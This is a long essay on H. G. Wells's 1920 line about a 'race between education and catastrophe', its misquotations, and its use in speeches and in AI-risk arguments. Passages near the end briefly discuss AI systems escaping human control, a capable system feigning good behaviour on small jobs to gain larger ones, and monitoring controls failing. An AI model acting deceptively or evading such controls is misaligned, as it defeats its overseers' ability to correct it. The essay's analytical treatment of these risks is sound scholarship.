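# H. G. Wells's "race between education and catastrophe" and its use in arguments about AI risk

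## What Wells wrote in 1920 and what he meant

Just after the First World War, the English writer H. G. Wells (1866–1946) wrote that "human history becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe." The sentence comes from the last chapter of his history of the world and was part of an argument for a single government of all mankind. People who write about artificial intelligence now borrow it to argue that human wisdom is falling behind human power.

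Wells was famous for novels such as *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds*, but he had written about schooling before he wrote fiction. During the war he tried to get the League of Nations Union, a British group that campaigned for an international peace organization, to sponsor a history of the world. No professional historian would commit to it, so Wells wrote most of it himself between October 1918 and November 1919. His wife Catherine typed and checked the drafts, and a group of advisers, including the classicist Gilbert Murray and the zoologist E. Ray Lankester, corrected them. George Newnes published the work in 24 fortnightly parts from November 22, 1919, and it came out as a book in 1920. It starts with the origin of the Earth and ends with the war and the peace treaties. It sold more than two million copies.

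Wells (1920) wrote *The Outline of History* for a practical purpose. In the introduction, he argued that there could be "no common peace and prosperity without common historical ideas". Faster communications had brought all peoples into close contact, and war had become a universal disaster that killed babies in their cradles and sank ships carrying food to neutrals. He thought peoples who knew only their own national traditions would drift into fighting. He applied the same reasoning within each country, where false ideas about the origin of social classes were spoiling domestic politics. He did not consider the remedy new. The Bible and the Koran had each given believers an account of how the world began and where they stood in it, and Wells wanted to restore a similar shared account, corrected by modern scholarship, as the basis of general education.

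### The argument of the last chapter

Wells begins the last chapter, which is about the future, with the treaties that followed the war, chiefly the Treaty of Versailles. He says that nobody considers them a permanent settlement. They ended the war but did not create an order that could prevent another.

Wells thought another war would be worse because weapons and transport had extended war's reach. He writes of war in general that "unless it is ended it will certainly end human society". The history blog Roads to the Great War (2021) includes this line in a selection of his remarks on the First World War. In his view, war's only law is the maximum destruction of the enemy's forces, and considerations of humanity and justice give way to it.

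Wells then argues for a world state, meaning a federal government of all mankind. Part of his case is historical. Political units had grown over ten thousand years from the family tribe to the large modern nation as communications improved. The United States, he says, would have been impossible before the printing press and the railway, and the telegraph and the aeroplane now required a larger unit still. He also argues that separate sovereign states will go on fighting for as long as they exist, so lasting peace requires a law above them. His case depends most on this step, because a reader could accept everything he says about modern weapons and still doubt that a world government is the only remedy.

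Finally, Wells thought a federal government could not hold together people who gave their first loyalty to a nation and regarded foreigners as rivals, so a long political education had to prepare them for it. He expected the finished world state to rest on universal schooling of a quality that no country had yet attempted.

### The sentence and the three words in it

Just before the famous sentence, Wells lists conflicts that may still lie ahead between classes, between races and over economic interests. He considers them unnecessary, though people may not manage to avoid them. Just after it, he writes that catastrophe had won, at least far enough to bring about the Great War, against both Christendom's attempts to unite people and "the unifying influence of the mechanical revolution". He cannot tell how much of its winnings catastrophe has still to collect, but he then adds that the world,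 it seems, "progresses and will progress".

Wells explained what he meant by education most clearly in *The New Teaching of History* (1921), a pamphlet answering his critics. He distinguished education from learning, the work of scholars, which exceptional people had pursued for many centuries. He considered education a much newer idea, "a training in common ideas" that prepares whole communities to cooperate. His favorite example of bad teaching was the English school history course that ran from 1066 to the death of Queen Anne and ignored the rest of the world. He said children should study history to see themselves as "actors and authors in a great drama" that began long before they were born.

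Wells meant something narrower by "education" than the word suggests today. He would not have counted higher literacy or more science degrees alone as education gaining ground. A country could train excellent engineers and still be losing the race if those engineers believed that their nation's interests came before everyone else's.

Wells uses "catastrophe" to mean war and violent social breakdown. His example is the First World War, and the class and race conflicts he lists just before the sentence may also count. People inflict these on one another deliberately, influenced by ideas that a different upbringing might have changed. Education is therefore a plausible defence against catastrophe in Wells's sense, but a much less obvious one against an earthquake or a faulty machine.

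The race has no single finishing line, since it continued after the catastrophe of 1914. But Wells did think it had to end eventually. Elsewhere in the chapter he says that unity must come sooner or later, or else "men must perish by their own inventions". The words "more and more" imply that the contest had always existed and that it mattered more as people became able to do each other greater harm.

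Technology can help either side in Wells's race. By the mechanical revolution he meant the new machines, power sources, transport and communications of the nineteenth century, which he distinguished from the industrial revolution, the change in how people organized work and wealth. Mindvessel's *The Outline of History*, an online edition of a later text, has one section on the mechanical revolution and another on its relation to the industrial one. In the paragraph about the race, catastrophe defeats both Christendom and the mechanical revolution, whose railways and telegraphs had been drawing mankind together. But the same revolution also produced the inventions by which men may perish. A steamship that carries grain between continents can also carry an army. The machines made a world community possible but also made the lack of one deadly, and which effect would prevail depended on what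 people had learned to want.

Wells wrote that a great process of education had to take place, but admitted that there were "no quantitative measures of education" to show how much people had to learn or how quickly they could learn it. He based his claim about the race on one very large event, the war, and a strong conviction about its cause. The claim is therefore limited as evidence, because without a measure of education nobody can say which side is ahead or whether the gap is widening.

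### Progress, and the Catholic objection to it

If the world "progresses and will progress", it is fair to ask how much the outcome of the race was in doubt. Wells says in the chapter that he rejects the possibility of mankind destroying itself, because he believes in the power of reason and in growing goodwill. He leaves open whether unity will come within a generation or so, or only after many generations of suffering.

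The historian of science Peter Bowler reads the book as a whole more cautiously. In *H. G. Wells and the Uncertainties of Progress*, he argues that Wells had given up the older picture of history as a ladder with a fixed top. Wells had learned from Darwin's theory to think of a branching tree, in which advances are occasional and unpredictable. Wells's friend and adviser Lankester had also argued that a species degenerates when it adapts to an easier life, an idea Wells had already used in *The Time Machine* for his two descendants of the human race. Bowler's account fits most of the *Outline* well, but it fits the confident line in the last chapter only if we read "it seems" as expressing some doubt.

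Catholic critics attacked the idea of progress on other grounds. The chief critic was the writer Hilaire Belloc, and the theologian Richard Downey joined him with a pamphlet. Wells reports that Belloc dismissed natural selection as a theory nobody had believed for twenty-five years, and that Downey defended the Fall, the doctrine that human beings began in moral innocence and lost it. In Downey's view, a history in which humans progress from an ape-like ancestor leaves out the most important event. Wells replied that he could find no evidence of a moral Fall, and that the evidence for a gradual descent from monkey-like animals was by then irresistible.

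Wells agreed with Downey's complaint that he had let his own philosophy into what was supposed to be a record of fact, but said that nobody could do otherwise: "You cannot stand on nothing and hold up a world." He still hoped to work with Catholic teachers, since he thought replacing the teaching of "national egotism" in schools was as much their task as his. He also offered to drop a disputed passage on the philosophy of the Church.

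Belloc returned to the subject at book length in 1926 with *A companion to Mr. Wells's "Outline of History"*. He credited Wells with sincerity and accurate dates, then attacked what Wells made of them. Wells answered with a short book, and Belloc replied to it.

The quarrel was a problem for Wells's program because education in his sense needs a history of mankind that everyone can share, and the first popular attempt at one had divided its readers over how the story begins. In the pamphlet, Wells fairly replied that hardly any critic had objected to treating history as a single whole. But his argument for peace also required people to agree on at least some of the contents of that history, which is harder than agreeing that there should be one.

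### Chapter 41 and chapter 40

Sources differ on the sentence's chapter number. WIST's *The Outline of History, Vol. 2, ch. 41, sec. 4 (1921)* (2020), an entry in an online collection of quotations, places it in chapter 41, section 4. In Mindvessel's text, the last chapter is chapter 40, "The Next Stage of History".

Wells's own revisions probably explain the difference. The two-volume edition that Macmillan published in New York in November 1920 has a fifth chapter on changes in the world's climate, and so does the "Revised and Corrected" edition that the Waverley Book Company published in London the same year. In 1921 Wells wrote that this chapter seemed a little heavy for many readers and that he might take it out. He also planned to move the chapter on the early speakers of Aryan languages, which he thought came too soon. The later table of contents omits the climate chapter and lists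 the Aryan chapter twentieth instead of fifteenth. From the Greeks onward, each chapter that the two versions share has a number one lower in the later version. "Seven Centuries in Asia", for instance, is chapter 31 in the 1920 editions and chapter 30 in the later one. The same change would make a last chapter numbered 41 into chapter 40.

The sentence is worded the same in WIST, which cites the 1921 printing, and in Roads to the Great War. The surrounding text may have changed. Wells kept files of corrections and periodically checked the book against them, and he warned in 1921 that new material might change his account of the Paris peace conference. The book dates from 1920, but a quotation of the surrounding argument may use later wording.

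### What became of the idea

Wells soon returned to the argument, more gloomily, in *The Salvaging of Civilization* (Wells, 1921). He attributed the whole problem to power, above all the amount of material power that one person can control. Until a couple of centuries earlier, human societies had run on the muscles of men and horses, with a little wind and water power. They fought often but seldom destroyed each other completely. Steam, coal, steel and modern chemistry ended that. He compared the nations to children who had always squabbled in a nursery and, thanks to science, now had poisoned razor blades and bombs. A nurse would step in to save real children, but "humanity has no nurse but its own poor wisdom".

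In this passage, Wells directly contrasts power with wisdom and says the most fundamental problem of the time is whether wisdom can rise to the occasion. Readers who know the "race" sentence from discussions of AI will find this passage closer to what they have in mind.

He also described what might happen if it could not. Exhausted societies would be too poor to fight another fully scientific war until they recovered, and then they would repeat the disaster with better weapons. The decline would continue until people had forgotten enough science to survive their quarrels again, or until the species died out. In 1920 he had ruled out extinction because he had faith in reason. Now he asked whether the human race was capable of the effort that would prevent it, and he did not answer.

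Wells did not think education alone would be enough to end war. The University of Illinois Library, in a note on its copy of the Newnes parts, summarizes him as believing that if everyone learned of the common evolutionary origin of mankind, they would see nationhood as a fiction and war would end. That is a fair account of his hopes for teaching, but it leaves out the world government he also wanted, with a navy to supersede the British one and artillery to supersede the French. He despised the new League of Nations because it had no forces of its own, and he likened it to a gardener sent out against a mad elephant with a rifle meant for shooting rooks. On this view, education makes people willing to accept a world government, which then keeps the peace through superior military force.

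As evidence that people could become willing, Wells pointed to the enthusiasm that greeted President Woodrow Wilson in 1918, when Wilson seemed to stand for a new order among nations. Wells thought that in almost every country one could have found men ready to die for Wilson. The evidence is striking, but the enthusiasm faded within months, and Wells himself described both patriotism and cosmopolitan feeling as passing moods that depend on outside suggestion. A world state would need something steadier, which is presumably why he went on to give two chapters of the book to a "Bible of Civilization" and two more to schools, colleges, newspapers and books.

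In *World Brain* (1938), a collection of lectures and essays, Wells took the idea further by proposing a permanent world encyclopedia that scholars would continually revise and that schools, universities and the public could all use. He intended it as a worldwide successor to the eighteenth-century French *Encyclopédie*, which had been a model for the *Outline*. In 1920 he had worried mostly about what children were taught, but by the late 1930s he was at least as worried that experts' knowledge had so little effect on what governments did. He still believed that better-organized knowledge could change the outcome.

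By 1945 Wells had abandoned the hope he had placed in teaching. *Mind at the End of Its Tether*, a short book published the year before he died, declares that the end of everything we call life is close and unavoidable. It says that human beings in their present form are finished and that, at most, a small and highly adaptable minority might survive for a time. Wells was old and ill, and the book is more a declaration than an argument, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a refutation of his earlier work. The catastrophe he had warned about in 1920 was a war between nations brought up on the wrong history. He now blamed a hostile turn in the universe itself, which no school could have prepared anyone for.

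## How the sentence was reworded and applied to AI

Wells lost his faith in teaching, but others kept quoting his sentence, often inaccurately. Politicians mostly used it to ask for better schools. Writers on AI seldom quote it, though several describe a similar race.

### Versions that Wells did not write

Wells wrote in the *Outline*, "Human history becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe." This is usually reworded as "Civilization is in a race between education and catastrophe." A University of Sydney blog post, *Civilisation is in a race between education and catastrophe*, wrongly credits the shorter wording to the *Outline*. The post adds, "Catastrophe is winning", and complains that after 150 years of free public schooling people admire passion more than reason. The shorter wording also circulates without Wells's name. On the publisher's website, it is the entire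 abstract of a book chapter titled *Introduction*. Nobody seems to have traced it to anything Wells published, and it probably began as a paraphrase.

The paraphrase omits the words "more and more", which Wells used to describe a trend. A civilization that "is in a race" could always have been in one, with the race no more urgent in the modern world than before.

Another version replaces "catastrophe" with "disaster". *Civilization is a race between disaster and education*, a page on the quotation site Quotewise, attributes the sentence to Wells but gives no book or date. "Disaster" also covers floods and earthquakes, which Wells did not have in mind.

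The longest version adds two sentences urging people to learn the truth and spread it as widely as they can, "For the truth is the greatest weapon we have." Quotewise's *Civilization is in a race between education and catastrophe* credits the whole passage to Wells, again without a source. WIST gives a chapter and section for the authentic sentence but lists the longer version only as "also attributed to Wells". Until someone finds the passage in his work, there is no good basis for quoting it as his. The sentiment is consistent with Wells's views, since he blamed false ideas for wars. But the passage reduces education to spreading facts, and he wanted something closer to a common upbringing.

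One misleading version uses only Wells's own words. Quotewise's *Human history becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe* uses an ellipsis to join the sentence to a later one, "Yet, clumsily or smoothly, the world, it seems, progresses and will progress." This omits the lines about catastrophe's victory in 1914 and makes the quotation much more cheerful than the original paragraph.

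### From the world state to the school budget

By 1960 the sentence was familiar enough to be quoted as a proverb. While campaigning for the Democratic presidential nomination, Kennedy (1960), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Athens, West Virginia*, used the "civilization" wording, called it an "old saying" and did not mention Wells. He wanted federal money for schools, and said the country was short of more than 135,000 classrooms and had 50,000 teachers working without adequate training. He said the Soviet Union was spending at least twice as large a share of its national income on education as the United States and would have three times as many scientists and engineers within a few years. He described the issue as "national survival" and told voters it was up to them to decide the winner of the race.

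The catastrophe Kennedy had in mind was at least partly the one Wells feared, since a contest between nuclear powers could end in war. But he meant almost the opposite of what Wells meant by education, because he wanted American schools to help their country keep ahead of another, and Wells thought that schools serving national rivalries were a cause of war.

President Lyndon Johnson opened his *Remarks Before the National Conference on Educational Legislation* (Johnson, 1965) by quoting the sentence exactly and naming Wells as its author. He was speaking at the White House on March 1, 1965, to about 200 officials of the National Education Association, the teachers' organization. He wanted their help in passing a bill that would spend about $1.2 billion, with priority for schools that served the poorest children. Without a good education, he said, those children would drop out, become delinquent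 or join the unemployed, and end up as "taxeaters instead of taxpayers". The catastrophe he described here was poverty at home. He came closer to Wells when he read a passage from his recent education message to Congress, which called armed power worthless without the "brain power to build a world of peace".

Some presidential appeals of the period omit the sentence, including Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on Education* (1962) and Johnson's *Special Message to the Congress on Education* (1968), written three years after his school bill became law. In his message, Kennedy relied on Thomas Jefferson's warning that no nation can be both ignorant and free, which he had also used in West Virginia.

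In 2005, forty years after Johnson's speech, Senator Max Baucus of Montana applied Wells's warning to the economy. *Floor Statement of U.S. Senator Max Baucus* quotes Wells exactly, after a verse from Isaiah and a line from Francis Bacon. The speech was the second in a series on American competitiveness, and Baucus wanted better education to keep the country's economy ahead of the rest of the world's.

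Other writers kept the catastrophe on Wells's scale. Edge's *Survival Depends on the Race Between Education and Catastrophe*, a short essay on a website where scientists discuss ideas, dates the remark to "about 1922" and rewords it as a prediction that survival would depend on the race. The writer thinks the violence of the twentieth century and mankind's new capacity "to obliterate the planet" bear out the prediction, and then turns to how American high schools teach science. This remedy is far removed from the danger, because better science lessons might produce citizens who understand nuclear weapons, but well-taught scientists built those weapons.

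In *Writer's Digest* in May 1986, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov paraphrased Wells by name and hoped that writers might add just enough to education for it to win "by even the narrowest of margins". WIST's *Your Future As A Writer* (2020) reproduces the passage.

*Widening Perspectives* (2019), a paper on the social benefits of astrobiology and space exploration, still uses the sentence in its original sense. It quotes the sentence from page 608 of the 1920 edition and explains that Wells thought a common historical perspective was the key to winning the race. The paper extends his program to "big history", which starts with the origin of the universe and treats human history as a late part of the story. It also draws on a 1991 argument by Reeves that understanding cosmic evolution gives people a reason for solidarity. Wells would have considered this education, since he began his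 own history with the origin of the Earth.

### Uses about AI

Although Wells's sentence is famous, no prominent text on catastrophic AI risk published through 2026 appears to quote it. The few faint traces of it in the literature on AI are in writing about education.

The clearest example is the name of a newsletter about parenting and schools, *Education & Catastrophe*. In its 86th issue, *The Duality of AI*, Tan reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Among those who thought superhuman AI was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Tan concludes that schools should embrace AI instead of banning it, partly because thinking about its implications is good practice in critical thinking. Tan neither quotes nor names Wells in the issue, and does not suggest that such lessons would make extinction less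 likely.

*Humanity's Common Code*, an admiring online essay about Wells, quotes the sentence exactly, and its author thinks the line "ought to be emblazoned" on walls. The passage is about Wells's faith in progress and education. Its only connection to AI is that the author teaches university staff how to use AI.

The novelist and critic Saikat Majumdar makes a similar argument without citing Wells. Writing in The Wire, an Indian news site, he argues that education in ethical citizenship could decide between "survival and collapse". He draws on Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, who compares AI systems to gifted children that pick up their values from the way people use them. On this view, if people use AI mainly for profit and war, the systems will learn to value profit and war, and humanity will be at their mercy once they are more powerful. Majumdar concludes that schools should teach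 ethics to the people whom the machines will imitate. Of all these arguments, his has the most in common with Wells's, since it makes moral education the defense against destruction. But it also assumes that machines will take on the character of their users, which depends on how developers train them.

In *The Essays–Chapter 4*, a collection of expert essays from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, Haruki Ueno asks for AI literacy at every level of education, ethical standards for developers, and international cooperation to avoid catastrophe. A columnist on Scoop, a New Zealand news site, describes a race between AI's power of reasoning and the human capacity for insight. The columnist puts hope in stillness and attention, arguing that reason was never suited to the growth of understanding. Wells, who trusted reason to save mankind, would have disliked that conclusion. Neither writer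 should count as using Wells's sentence.

### Sagan, Tegmark, and Goldin and Katz

Writers on AI risk have sources other than Wells for the idea that power has outrun wisdom. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside quote his warning in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Sagan is describing a wisdom gap, the difference between what a technology lets people do and their ability to manage it well. His claim does not require a race, because the gap would be dangerous even if it had stopped growing.

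The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, turned the comparison into a race. *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, 2016) describes a race between the growing power of technology and "the growing wisdom with which we ...". It cites headlines from 2015 about an AI that had mastered 49 Atari games, a Pentagon request for $12 billion for AI weapons, the editing of genes in human embryos, and a Russian cobalt bomb. The race was therefore about technology in general, with AI as a leading example. The phrase "wisdom race" has spread beyond Tegmark's institute. The Council of Independent Colleges, an American association, used it to advertise a discussion of AI in higher education, asking "Are we losing the wisdom race in advancing AI?" The phrase is Tegmark's and should not be credited to Wells, although Wells had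 contrasted power with wisdom in 1921.

*The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), by the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, has a title even closer to Wells's sentence, but the book is about wages. New technology tends to raise employers' demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges raise the supply. If demand for graduates, relative to other workers, grows by 3% a year and their relative supply grows by 4%, graduates become easier to hire and their wage advantage shrinks, whereas supply growth of only 2% would widen it. Goldin and Katz argue that American schooling kept ahead of demand for much of the twentieth century and then slowed, and that this helps explain why wage inequality rose from about 1980. Katz used the phrase again in the title of a paper he posted in September 2025, *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*.

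Losing this race makes a society more unequal, which is a serious harm but not a catastrophe in Wells's sense. Education here means skills that employers will pay for, and a country could supply plenty of them while teaching its children to despise foreigners. Someone who says that education must keep up with AI may be worried about jobs or about survival, and a good response to one worry may do nothing for the other.

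### What changes in the move to AI

When people apply Wells's race to AI, they usually replace "education" with "wisdom", and their practical proposals are for safety research or regulation. Safety research is specialist work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Wells would have called it learning, not education. Regulation is even further from education, since it works by compulsion, which Wells's plan assigned to the world government rather than the schools.

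The meaning of "catastrophe" also changes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside divide the risks into malicious use, competition between developers or countries, accidents in organizations, and AI systems that escape human control. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus is close to Wells's idea of catastrophe, because a person chooses to do harm. Loss of control is different, because an AI system could pursue goals nobody intended. Competition between developers has also given "race" another meaning. In the usual phrase "the AI race", the competitors are companies and countries trying to build powerful systems before their rivals, and education is not one of them.

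Tegmark's version makes technology the opponent, whereas Wells had machines on both sides of the race. The change matters for policy because people can improve their chances in a race against technology by slowing it down. Tegmark's institute proposed this in a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Wells wanted to change what people did with their machines, and his argument in the *Outline* did not depend on delaying them.

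Finally, writers on AI who use the sentence usually leave out Wells's world state. Kennedy and Johnson had already done so when they used the sentence to support national spending on schools. Ueno's call for international cooperation keeps a little of Wells's plan, but cooperation leaves every government free to withdraw. Wells despised the League of Nations for a similar weakness.

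## Does the argument about wisdom and AI hold?

The argument that power is outrunning wisdom has four premises when writers apply it to AI:

1. The power of AI is growing fast.
2. People's ability to manage it is growing more slowly.
3. If this continues, catastrophe is likely.
4. More education or wisdom could change the outcome in time.

The word "race" is ambiguous here. In a gap race, the important things are how far ahead one runner is and whether that lead is growing. In a deadline race, people have to learn a particular lesson before an irreversible event, and the distance between the runners doesn't matter.

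Human wisdom can grow more slowly than AI's power and still reach the level needed to prevent a disaster in time. Suppose both start at zero, and power rises by 10 units a year and wisdom by 2, so the gap widens by 8 units every year. If a disaster becomes possible when power reaches 80, and people know how to prevent it once wisdom reaches 10, they learn how in year five, three years before they need to. If prevention required 20 units of wisdom, they would learn how in year ten, two years too late, even though the gap would have grown at the same rate.

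Something like this happened with the ozone layer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production of these gases. People hardly became wise enough in those 13 years to manage industrial chemistry in general, but governments learned about the danger of one group of chemicals soon enough to act.

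The first two premises describe a gap race, and the other two are about a deadline. Even very good evidence that the gap is widening would not show whether a deadline is close.

### AI's progress and the speed of government

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a capabilities index. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Congress is considering a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, as the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If Epoch's trend continued, the best score would rise by about 21 points (14 × 1.5) in those 18 months.

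Globaia explains beside its chart of the index that the scale is arbitrary, so only the distance between two models is meaningful. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The gap between the models Congress had voted on and those the evaluators would start work on would therefore be slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The real gap could be larger still. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about 12 points above the company's best model in June. The trend would have predicted a rise of about 6.

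This is a clear case of governance lag, but it does not show that the lag is dangerous. The index measures performance on tests, and we cannot tell from it how many points separate a harmless model from one that could help someone kill millions of people. A well-written law can stay current as models improve by covering every model above a certain level of risk. There is also no index of governance to compare with Epoch's, just as Wells had no measure of education.

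The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to treating test scores as power. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from the products companies build and from how people use them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they had to redesign their factories first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

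The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption, so it is a mistake to focus on the most careful ones. Hospitals were slow to buy AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The group also expects AI companies to be among the most important users, and these companies don't need approval from a hospital committee.

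Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that slow adoption holds back economic change, but an attacker does not have to reorganize a company before doing harm. So the first premise is well supported for what AI can do, including for criminals, and less well supported for its effect on the economy.

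There is plenty of evidence that government moves slowly. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) review the main attempts to regulate AI. The governor of California vetoed a state safety bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The European Union's AI Act took effect, but it does not directly address the risk of human extinction. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens, and that medicine, aviation and other risky industries already have rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI.

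The US government can also act very fast. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. At Epoch's rate, the frontier would move less than one point in those 19 days. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode.

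However, a government can act quickly and still manage badly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that executive action tempts American officials because ordinary policymaking can be blocked at so many points. An official can stop a model with an order, but helping schools, hospitals and power companies defend themselves takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. The second premise is therefore mostly true of preparation and false of emergency powers. A government that can act quickly only through emergency powers has to recognize the emergency in time.

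### Would a widening gap lead to catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the argument holds, largely because of how organizations give machines responsibility. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They would rather counter misuse of AI by strengthening defences at the point of attack than by relying on models to refuse. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, and a company that sells materials for making viruses can screen its customers.

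They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

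The AI Futures Project replies that uncertainty about a risk is a poor reason to act as if the risk were zero. It gives the example of COVID-19 in early March 2020, when some observers thought a severe pandemic was unlikely because the world seldom changes that quickly, while others saw cases growing and prepared. The group admits that it could have chosen a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The COVID-19 example shows that waiting for certainty can be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts about AI are right.

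The two sides differ more deeply over how capable AI will become. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and similar controls can work on systems near the human level. But it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years of its 2025 essay, and to become so capable that these controls are useless. A good password keeps out an ordinary thief but not a determined national intelligence agency. If that forecast is right, the paperclip robot is a misleading example, because a much more capable system could behave well in small jobs to get bigger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can detect such deception, partly by using other AI systems.

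Recent evidence gives some support to both sides. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing.

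That finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the models of July 2026, which were not close to causing a catastrophe. It is less reassuring about later models, since the July models were safe mainly because of a limit that developers are working to remove. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low. But it also found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, the process the AI Futures Project worries about most.

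None of this establishes that catastrophe is likely. Druzin and colleagues think international law obliges states to regulate AI as a threat to human existence, but even they say that most experts who warn of the danger do not claim it is highly probable. They base their own argument on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty when delay could cause irreversible harm. The third premise would be easier to defend if "likely" were changed to "a serious possibility", and the argument would still support taking precautions.

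### Could education make the difference?

Many of the people building AI already know about the danger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and his company released its record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 less than two months later. Aguirre (2025) offers one explanation in *Keep the Future Human*: each company or country in the race thinks it would be the best steward of the power it seeks.

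This is a collective action problem. Suppose two developers can each pause or continue. Each would most like to continue while its rival pauses, and least like to pause while its rival continues. Both would rather pause together than continue together. But each is better off continuing whatever the other does, so both continue. Explaining this to them does not help, because they already reason this way.

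*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar trap between the United States and China, in which fear of falling behind pushes both to cut corners on safety. It adds that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so American talk of a race could help to create one. Companies can escape the trap more easily than countries. Narayanan and Kapoor list meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation among the industries that once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made companies bear the costs. Countries have no regulator above them, and Wells wanted a world state to fill that role.

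Wells's distinction between education and learning offers a partial reply. A developer who understands the risks of AI has learning. Education, as he meant it, would change whom the developers and their governments regarded as rivals. It could also change the choice the developers face. If both came to believe that continuing would probably kill everyone, neither would expect to gain from winning, and each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Aguirre puts his hope in the wider public, who could give governments the will to impose limits if they realized what was happening.

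The problem with this reply is that education takes a long time. A child who started school at six in 2026 could not vote until 2038. Wells's program might suit a danger that builds over generations, but if the danger comes sooner, the people who need persuading are already adults.

Nielsen objects that knowledge is itself a source of destructive power. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he asks whether people will one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably find some if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would greatly speed up the discovery.

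Nielsen's argument depends on how often nature has surprised people. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said that the atomic bomb would never go off. The idea that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city would seem absurd to someone who did not know a great deal of modern physics. Researchers have also found dangerous knowledge by accident, as when they made mousepox far more lethal. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". Nielsen therefore does not think making AI obedient would be enough, since an obedient system would also serve a murderous cult.

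Wells could answer that a recipe for ruin is a product of learning, and that political education would leave fewer people wanting to use it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists among its members, and their scientific education did not prevent the attack. But this answer works less well here than it did for war, because a few people are enough to use a recipe for ruin. A world war needs millions of people to fight or to supply those who do, so changing most people's minds could prevent it. If one person in 100 million would use a recipe for ruin, that is about 80 people in a world of eight billion, and education that halved that number would still leave 40.

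A more hopeful objection is that AI itself could do much of the learning and defending, so human education would matter less. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Anyone can download these tools, but they have been used mainly for defense, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. AI may similarly help detect orders for dangerous biological materials, and Aguirre thinks limited AI tools could help people govern more powerful systems.

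Attackers have these tools too and can gain the advantage for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early years of the internet. They also think restrictions on the best models would give defenders a few months at most before similar models became widely available, and a hospital may need longer than that to repair its systems. This is again close to Wells's distinction, because AI can supply technical knowledge about the flaw, but people still have to decide that strangers' hospitals are worth paying to protect.

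### The century since 1920

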